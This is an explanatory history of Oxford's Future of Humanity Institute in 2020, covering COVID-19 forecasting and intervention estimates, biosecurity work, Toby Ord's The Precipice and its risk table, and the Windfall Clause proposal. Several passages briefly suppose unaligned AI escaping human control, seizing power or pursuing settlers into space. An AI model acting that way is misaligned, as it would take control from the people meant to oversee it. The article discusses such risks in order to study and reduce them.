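# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2020: The Precipice, the Pandemic and the Start of the Hiring and Fundraising Freeze

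## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did the pandemic change its work?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival and the effects of future technology. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty) housed the institute and administered its hiring and grants. The journalist Tom Ough reported in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that FHI outgrew the Faculty and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

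FHI's central subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. The definition includes disasters that leave people alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. FHI also had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Toby Ord, a senior philosopher at FHI, had helped found the movement.

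By the end of 2019 the institute had teams on AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of how present-day actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. Its Research Scholars Programme, launched in 2018, gave early-career researchers two-year posts. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) put the peak at around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Sandberg worked there almost from the start, and warned that his history was neither unbiased nor complete. The institute announced 50% more office space in the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), but two years later its rooms in Littlegate House, in central Oxford, were full again.

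Most of the money for this growth came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced that Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures would give FHI up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty's history. FHI received £6 million up front, and the donors earmarked the rest for recruiting staff, so more than half of the pledge depended on FHI's ability to hire.

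### The warning and the empty office

According to Sandberg, the biosecurity team noticed reports of a new coronavirus in early 2020, shortly before Ord's book *The Precipice* appeared, and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. Sandberg gives no date for the warning, and FHI still held a release event for the book on 6 March, about two weeks before Britain locked down. In its update for January to March, which supports the outline of his account, the Future of Humanity Institute (2020) reported that it had tightened its precautions "a little while before" the rest of the university and the country, and that everybody was now working from home. FHI therefore acted days or weeks before Oxford's administrators, which was useful to its staff but did not amount to predicting the pandemic.

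Remote work hurt FHI more than it would have hurt a department with a timetable. The institute held very few planning meetings and relied largely on chance conversations. Video calls work well enough for arranged meetings but do little for unplanned conversations. Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, described a central room ringed with whiteboards, where staff left interesting sketches up for days or weeks so that others could add to them, and a kitchen for six where more than a dozen researchers squeezed in for lunch. Sandberg recalled standing in a dripping raincoat because somebody had started explaining an idea before he could reach his desk.

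The research scholars probably lost the most. They had come to learn by being near senior people, and four new ones joined in the same quarter that the office emptied. Nobody seems to have measured the damage, but papers kept appearing, and Sandberg judged that the institute "still functioned".

During the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city. Sandberg dates the move to 2021. FHI shared the new premises with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Ough found that the new offices had no whiteboard room, that cardboard boxes stayed unopened for months and that senior staff came in less often than before. By then a hiring freeze was also reducing the number of staff, so it is hard to say how much of the quiet in the offices was due to the pandemic.

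### Forecasts for governments

The biosecurity team was busier in the same months than it had ever been. Cassidy Nelson, a team member, worked with the UK government and helped set up a study of community testing for the virus, which was to begin in Oxford. FHI's quarterly update also recorded requests for advice "at the highest level of government" in Britain and the Czech Republic.

The Czech connection was Jan Kulveit, a researcher who usually worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kulveit and Leech described in *Experimental longtermism* how he dropped that work for a full year to join the response to COVID-19. By the end of March, he and a group of research scholars and outside collaborators had launched EpidemicForecasting.org. The project forecast the course of the first wave and compiled a database of government measures. It later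 added an online calculator that let users choose a set of measures, adjust their strength to local conditions and see how they would affect transmission.

Sandberg reports that officials from several governments received custom analysis and that the project reached 10,000 users a day. No published count supports that figure, and it measures visits, not whether the project changed any minister's decisions. FHI also shares the credit with other groups. In *What we tried*, Kulveit, writing as Jan K, described the effort as almost always collective, the work of the forecasting project, a group of advisers to the Czech government and many effective altruist researchers. The project remained limited to the first wave, partly because Oxford found a grant to extend it too difficult to accept.

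### Which measures slowed the virus?

The most lasting product of the forecasting work was a paper in *Science*, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020). It estimated how much each of seven common non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs or vaccines) had reduced transmission in 41 countries, 34 of them European, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. An early version was already circulating in June, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020), FHI's counterpart at Cambridge, highlighted in its newsletter the paper's finding that schools might play a surprisingly large part in transmission.

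In March 2020 many governments closed schools, banned gatherings and shut restaurants in quick succession. When infections then fell, no one could tell from the fall alone which measure had caused it. Comparing countries helps because they acted in different orders and at different speeds. If one country closes its schools a week before its restaurants and another does the reverse, each of those weeks provides some evidence about one measure without the other. For the average pair of measures, the team had 504 "country-days" on which one was in force and the other was not. The pair with the fewest, limits on gatherings of 1,000 and of 100 people, had 148.

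The analysis turned on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. The team first worked backwards from reported cases and deaths to infections, allowing about 11 days between infection and a confirmed case and about 22 days between infection and death. The daily growth in infections then gave an estimate of R for each country and day. Finally, they assumed that every measure multiplies R by a factor of its own:

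R = R₀ × exp(−α₁x₁) × exp(−α₂x₂) × …

Here R₀ is the country's reproduction number with no measures in place, x is 1 on days when the measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of the measure. The measure cuts R by a fraction 1 − exp(−α).

A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as data come in. Brauner and colleagues began with a mild expectation that measures help, placing 80% of the starting probability on a reduction in R. Their computer program then searched for the combinations of strengths that best fitted all 41 countries at once. The model was also hierarchical, meaning that each country had its own value of α, scattered around a shared average. This limited how far one country with strange data could shift the average.

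Two researchers independently looked up the date of every measure, each spending about an hour and a half per country, and paid contractors then entered the dates again. The team ended the study period for each country when that country first lifted a measure, because a school that reopens with small classes and distancing doesn't operate as it did before it closed.

The table gives the results. The last column comes from 206 re-runs with altered data or assumptions. In these, the team labelled a median cut in R small if it was below 17.5%, moderate if it was between 17.5% and 35%, and large if it was higher.

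| Measure | Median cut in R | 95% prediction interval | Label in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people or fewer | 23% | 0 to 40% | moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 or fewer | 34% | 12 to 52% | moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 or fewer | 42% | 17 to 60% | large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed (bars, restaurants, gyms) | 18% | −8 to 40% | moderate in 58% |
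| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | moderate in 98% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | small in 96% |

The intervals are wide because they cover differences between countries as well as uncertainty about the average. A negative value means R went up. The figures for gatherings and businesses are cumulative, so the 27% for closing most businesses already includes the 18% for closing the riskiest ones.

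Cutting R by a given percentage reduces new infections by a larger percentage after several rounds of transmission. With the study's average R₀ of 3.3, five days between one infection and the next in the chain, and no measures in place, 100 new infections lead to 330 more after five days and about 129,000 in the sixth round, after thirty days (100 × 3.3⁶). Closing schools and universities lowers R by 38%, to 2.05 (3.3 × 0.62), and the sixth round then brings about 7,300 new infections, 94% fewer.

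The epidemic in this example is still growing. If the government also limits gatherings to ten people and closes high-risk businesses, R becomes 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.82 = 0.97, and 100 infections fall to about 85 after thirty days. Brauner and colleagues wrote that this combination would probably have brought R below 1. But 0.97 is only just below 1, and with intervals as wide as those in the table, some countries would not have got R that low. All the measures together cut R by an estimated 77% (67 to 85%).

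The low figure for stay-at-home orders drew attention. Countries that issued such an order had almost always taken all the other measures already or took them at the same time, so the 13% is only the effect the order added to theirs. Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London had earlier found a large effect for "lockdown", but their category combined several measures, so the two estimates measure different things. The *Science* paper suggests that some governments could have stopped the growth of their epidemics without confining people to their homes.

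### How far to trust the estimates

The 206 re-runs are reassuring, but 125 of them varied the same three quantities (the time between successive infections and the two reporting delays), and only three changed the structure of the model. A result that held "in 96% of conditions" was therefore tested more against uncertainty about delays than against the possibility that this was the wrong kind of model. Brauner and colleagues saw the problem and also reported each group of tests separately, with similar trends in each. They checked the model on countries left out of the fitting as well, and its forecasts held up for as long as two months.

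A later study by an outside team, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, applied a different model to the same data. It found generally smaller effects but ranked the measures in much the same order. The two models were similarly built, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unlike methods would be. Still, the results suggest that the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

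Voluntary caution is harder to account for. People changed their habits in March 2020 for many reasons, and a model that includes only government orders can credit them with changes that would have happened anyway. Brauner and colleagues tested for this by leaving out one known measure at a time, and by adding others from a second dataset, and found that the remaining estimates changed little. But the test only partly imitates the effect of voluntary caution, because a school closure begins on a set date, whereas fear builds gradually and may peak just as governments act. The team conceded that it "cannot provide certainty". The question was still open in 2023, when Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined how voluntary behaviour affects such estimates in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*.

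The finding on schools has the same weakness, but worse. Closing schools may have worked partly because parents took it as a sign that the danger was serious. The data also could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because nearly every country closed both within days. Only Iceland and Sweden closed universities alone. The 38% figure therefore could not support an argument for closing primary schools in particular.

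The authors also warned against using the estimates in reverse to predict the effects of reopening, and against assuming that the effects would stay the same. Many of them studied the second wave in a follow-up paper, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021). Flaxman and three of his co-authors from the Imperial study joined them.

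The *Science* paper can fairly be described as led from FHI, although most of its authors worked elsewhere. Four of the 19 were listed with an FHI affiliation: Jan Brauner, Mrinank Sharma, Joshua Teperowski Monrad and Jan Kulveit. Brauner and Sharma were two of the three joint lead authors, and Kulveit was the senior author. In its announcement, *FHI paper published in Science*, the team described all the lead authors as FHI employees or affiliates. It also thanked BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, for funding the forecasting project that the paper grew out of.

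Sandberg's history goes further and calls the paper one of the ten "most widely referenced" in the history of *Science*. The closest evidence is Altmetric's count of online attention, which includes social media posts. In April 2024, Altmetric ranked *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* 12th among 83,338 items from the journal. About 90% of the X users who had shared it were members of the public. The claim is therefore nearly right about online attention, and may have been exactly right at an earlier date. But most academics would read it as a claim about citations by other scientists, and these figures don't support that.

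### Engineered organisms and evidence to Parliament

In 2020 the team continued to work on its older concern, the deliberate or accidental release of an engineered pathogen. Gregory Lewis and co-authors including Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, of FHI's AI governance team, published *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*. Attribution means tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. In Sandberg's summary, biotechnology is giving more people the power to create pathogens, and better tracing is one way to manage that. Laboratories have a reason to be careful if they expect investigators to identify them.

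In another paper that year, Sandberg and Nelson compared the actors who might cause harm, including amateur "biohackers", disgruntled scientists and governments, and asked which pose the most risk as the technology advances. The answer matters for policy because a rule that restrains hobbyists may not stop a state programme.

Sandberg names eight institute staff whom Parliament invited to speak over the years, including Lewis and Nelson, who argued publicly in 2020 for a national institute for biological security. Bostrom and colleagues also sent written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was examining plans for a new research funding agency. They recommended that the agency focus on existential risks.

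## What did The Precipice argue, and how have its estimates held up?

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was FHI's fullest public case for taking existential risk seriously. It went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020, the day before the institute's release event. Ord argued that humanity has entered a short and unusually dangerous period, in which it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to be sure of avoiding it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

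The pandemic helped the book find readers. An extract on diseases like COVID-19 was the most read article in the Guardian's US edition on the day the book launched, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord was a trustee.

### A long future and a new danger

Ord starts with how long humanity could survive. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, perhaps trillions of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in 1984, arguing that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because the remaining 1% could rebuild.

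Ord also appeals to the past, since a catastrophe would waste everything that earlier generations built and handed on. A reader who doubts that we owe anything to people who may never exist can still accept this argument. But the claim that extinction is *uniquely* bad, and not just terrible, depends heavily on those future people. Trial and error, the usual way of managing danger, also doesn't work for existential catastrophes, because nobody can learn from one and avoid the next.

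Ord argues that the dangerous period began with the first atomic bomb. His most vivid example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were trying to force to the surface near Cuba on 27 October 1962. The crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire. B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard and refused.

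Ord estimates a 10 to 50% chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have become a nuclear war. He doesn't treat this as the chance of an existential catastrophe, because it's far from certain that such a war would end civilisation for good. He estimates the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the whole twentieth century at about 1 in 100.

### How low is natural risk?

To show that human-made dangers dominate, Ord needs a ceiling on the natural ones, including any that scientists have not yet discovered. Adding up asteroids and volcanoes won't provide it, since the list may be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival instead. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, then

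chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. ("An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" gives 1 in 200 million, which does not match its own formula.) Either we have been extremely lucky or the true risk is lower. The paper puts the yearly risk almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which would have left about one chance in a million of surviving this long, and likely below 1 in 87,000, which would have left about one chance in ten. Counting the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the likely ceiling to 1 in 870,000.

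Over a century, those two likely upper bounds come to about 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's estimate of natural risk is around 1 in 10,000 per century, so the record of our species alone isn't enough to support it. He needs the longer record of the genus, or other evidence.

An obvious objection is that only a species that has lasted long enough to produce scientists can do this calculation. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, everyone who looks back will see a long record of survival, however dangerous their world was.

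Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied by modelling how long a species takes to develop science as well as how long it takes to go extinct. If science takes a million years to appear on average, while extinction typically comes within a thousand, almost every species dies out before developing science. The rare exceptions develop it very early, after about a thousand years, so their scientists would look back on a short record. When science depends on a single chance step, correcting for the bias raises the ceiling on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

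The reply fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because survival up to that point then provides no information. The authors find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but spread through Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests the timing was not fixed.

They also checked the ceiling against evidence that depends much less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. This evidence is harder to dismiss than the modelling because those events had little effect on whether humans would exist to observe them.

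The ceiling covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons, and it is a weak guide to natural diseases, which can now spread by plane. It also applies only to extinction, not to the permanent collapse of civilisation, because early humans had no civilisation.

### Ord's table of risks

These are Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

| Source of catastrophe | Estimate | Percentage |
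|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
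| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Adding the rows gives 19%, but that double-counts futures in which more than one disaster would have struck. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 and so on down the table, or 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, close enough to one in six for figures this rough. Without AI, the chance falls to about 9%.

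"Unaligned" AI means systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 10% estimate multiplies a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He argues that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence and would give up that advantage by building such a system.

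His figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones because a weapons designer may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and they kill their hosts only so far as killing helps them spread.

Ord presents all of these estimates as personal judgements, and says the few pages he spends on each danger are not meant to compel readers to accept his number. He gives numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean 1% or 99%. The total also assumes that humanity will recognise the dangers and respond. If the world carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the risk at about one in three, double his total.

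He adds that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If they all erred in the same direction, the total could be as low as about 6% or as high as about 47%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentator writing as MichaelA thought even a factor of three was too confident for such a subject. He also couldn't tell which disasters the AI figure covers. It clearly includes an AI system seizing power, but may not include a dictator using an obedient one. The ambiguity is serious because AI accounts for more than half of the total.

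### What other forecasters think

Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk reached a number of similar size before Ord did. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. But the survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference are likely to be worried already.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. About half were specialists in the relevant fields, and half were "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range predictions. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

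The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, which they defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

Ord's total should be higher than these extinction figures because it covers a longer period and includes permanent collapse and dystopia. These differences may explain the gap between his estimate and the median expert's, but they seem unlikely to explain the gap with the median superforecaster's unless collapse and dystopia are many times more likely than extinction.

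It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. The experts know the subject, but some of them probably chose it because they were worried. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who are accurate in the short term tend to make particular long-term forecasts. Even a strong link would be indirect evidence, and a correct prediction of extinction could never be scored.

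The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the estimates one at a time in a series on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He argues that several, including those for climate change and engineered pandemics, go well beyond the evidence.

### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord's plan has three phases. Humanity must first reach what he calls existential security, where risk is low and stays low, then undertake a "long reflection", and only then start working to achieve its potential.

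Security does not require zero risk, but a low, steady risk isn't enough. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%, however long the future lasts. *What is existential security* points out that a steady risk would also be enough if it were tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1%.

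The book makes 51 suggestions for policy and research, many of them modest. The Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's.

The long reflection is much more speculative. Once humanity is safe, Ord wants it to spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible, while ordinary life carries on. But someone would have to restrain any group that preferred to act sooner, and an authority strong enough to do that for centuries might create the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

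### The time of perils

Thorstad's best-known objection grants Ord his high estimate. In *High risk, low reward* he asks what follows if the risk *stays* high. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad takes a simple model from Ord himself. In it, the future is worth only four times the present century if existential risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times the present century if the risk is 0.1%. Removing a fraction of this century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth that same fraction of a century's value. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk began at 20% or 2%. That is still a great deal of good, but it isn't astronomical, and it needn't outweigh work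 on poverty.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. At 20% risk, the same cut is worth half a century if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of that number.

The assumption that risk is high now but will soon become very low does rescue the argument. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The value of reducing risk now depends almost entirely on how low the risk later falls. If it is 1 in 6 per century for three centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century ever after, then on Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 116 centuries. If the risk instead settles at 1 in 100 per century, the same cut is worth about 1.2 centuries.

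Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Ord argues that the present level of risk can't last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or perish. This is true, but the argument gives no reason to expect safety, since perishing is one of the two outcomes. His better reasons are that institutions and knowledge built now could reduce risk across many later centuries, and that humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

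Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agreed with Thorstad that dealing with risks one by one would not be enough and that humanity needs a "game-changer". The paper considered whether settling space could be one. Distance would protect settlers from an asteroid or a plague on Earth, but less so from a hostile AI that could follow them.

Another reply is that the time of perils hypothesis need not be probable. Someone who gives the safe future in the example above only a 1% chance still gets more than a century's worth of value from the same cut in risk. Thorstad accepts this kind of arithmetic. He estimates that a credence of 1 in 100,000 in the hypothesis takes five orders of magnitude off the value claimed for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. That could still leave ten orders of magnitude, so he offers the objection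 as one of several that may together be enough to defeat the case for longtermism.

None of this bears on whether the one-in-six estimate is right. If it is, people alive today have ample reason to reduce the risk for their own sake and their children's, regardless of how much the distant future matters.

### Ord's revisions

Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said which way each had shifted but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

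He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, on which many of the direst predictions depended. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk lay in the extreme cases, so the narrower range was good news even though its lower end rose.

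The nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had withdrawn its support. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

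Ord saw no clear direction in pandemic risk. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected the first to take at least two. But international unity lasted only a few months, researchers continued to make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Such weak spending after such a strong warning weakens both his pandemic estimate and his estimate of total risk, which he had halved from one in three to one in six because he believed near misses would prompt people to act.

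Ord's verdict on AI was also mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no knowledge of human values. Language models had since been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so he thought the remaining problem was getting them to be guided by ethics rather than teaching it to them. They were also not inherently agents, although he expected people to turn them into agents, as developers since have. But he feared that the race among the largest technology companies would push laboratories into riskier releases. He was more encouraged by governments, which within 16 months had gone from largely ignoring existential risk from AI to holding a summit on it.

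### Influence on governments and the UN

One clear example of the book's influence is a short essay on existential risks by Ord and two co-authors in the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. It brought the idea to readers who normally read about poverty, health and schooling. An essay by invited contributors doesn't commit the UN to anything, but Ord said in his 2024 talk that the organisation had begun to treat existential risk as a priority.

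In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord by name in his speech to the UN General Assembly. He used a comparison from the first chapter of *The Precipice*, in which a species' lifespan of a million years is scaled to a human life of eighty. On that scale humanity is now sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble. Johnson was calling for action on climate change ahead of that autumn's summit in Glasgow. Ord had rated climate change a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

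## What did FHI researchers propose for AI's profits and for digital minds?

Ord worried most about AI that escapes human control. In two other works from 2020, FHI researchers asked what should happen if AI succeeds and creates enormous wealth. A team of six proposed a way for companies to share their profits. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered whether some AI systems might themselves have a claim on the world's resources, perhaps a stronger one than humans have.

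### A promise made before anyone is rich

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large. They suggested a rough threshold of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Most of the team belonged to FHI's AI governance group, which left Oxford in 2021. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, listed an OpenAI email address, and OpenAI was among the funders.

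The proposal depends on companies signing early, because a promise to give away part of an enormous fortune costs little while the fortune is unlikely and much more once it becomes likely. The team imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. After discounting the future at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay; the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum, but the cost would be 20 times as high if the chance were 20%.

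In return, a signatory might win goodwill from customers, recruit idealistic researchers more cheaply and give governments less reason to tax or seize its profits. The report cites a precedent for the last motive. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs, made so much money that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

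Company directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, which could limit their power to give away billions. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts allow "reasonable" gifts to charity and use 10% of taxable income as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. The options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd for a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it.

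The promise would be enforceable as an ordinary contract if the body that distributes the money took on duties in return. American courts can also enforce a donor's promise to a charity even if the charity gave nothing in return, although California and New York require that someone has acted in reliance on the promise. The legal case for enforcement is plausible, but no court has ruled on a promise like this one.

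### What would Nvidia and OpenAI owe?

The team sketched a schedule that works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. They offered it as an illustration and expected others to improve it. The dollar figures below are based on a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round number close to the present level.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Share owed on profits in this bracket |
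|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10 to 100% | above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of those between 1% and 2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profits. The small payments in the second bracket are there for a legal reason, since a company that has been paying for years will struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

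When the team wrote, only Saudi Aramco had profits above the first bracket. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, may now be above it too. If Nvidia had signed and its net income were $65.3 billion a quarter, or $261.2 billion a year, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $141.2 billion. That comes to about $1.4 billion, or roughly half a percent of its profits. The true bill would be a little higher, because the clause counts profits before tax. Nvidia's profits would have to grow more than fourfold before the 20% rate applied.

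OpenAI would owe nothing, because it still runs at a loss. So far, a clause signed only by AI developers could have failed to cover the largest profits of the AI boom, which went to a company that sells them chips. It would also not cover investors' large gains from rising share prices while a company still loses money. O'Keefe and colleagues considered tying payments to a company's market value instead, but noted that the company might then have to pay in years when it made no profit.

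### Would companies sign, and would they pay?

A company with trillions at stake could spend far more on escaping the clause than anyone had spent on drafting it. The team considered the likely ways a company might try. Moving profits to a subsidiary would fail if the clause covered the whole corporate group. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, since a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help, because the sale price would count as profit.

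These answers work well against familiar kinds of evasion, but the team admitted that they are much weaker against a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. It suggested, among other things, giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help them in court, but both help only while courts still work.

Investors might also prefer a competitor that had made no such promise. To address this, the team proposed making the payments in shares and giving new investors first claim on the profits. It conceded that the project might not be worth pursuing if a clause unavoidably created bad incentives.

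*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gave a better reason to sign the clause, which is that it could make a race between AI companies less dangerous. The paper adapted an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

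How much risk the companies take depends on their "enmity", e. At e = 1 a company regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster, and at e = 0 as no worse than winning. If the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, then

winner's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the winner must give away a share τ of the prize, losing no longer means losing everything. The clause therefore multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much the companies dislike the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. If d is 0.2 and the winner gives away half, enmity falls to 0.44 and the chance of disaster to 55%. If the winner gives away 80%, enmity falls to 0.19, less than the leader's advantage, and the risk disappears. On a scale where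 a safe victory without a clause is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.25 to 0.84 and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.68.

The example depends on a much larger gift than the FHI schedule would require, since the schedule's highest rate is 50%. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. The benefit shrinks if rivals dislike the causes the winner would fund.

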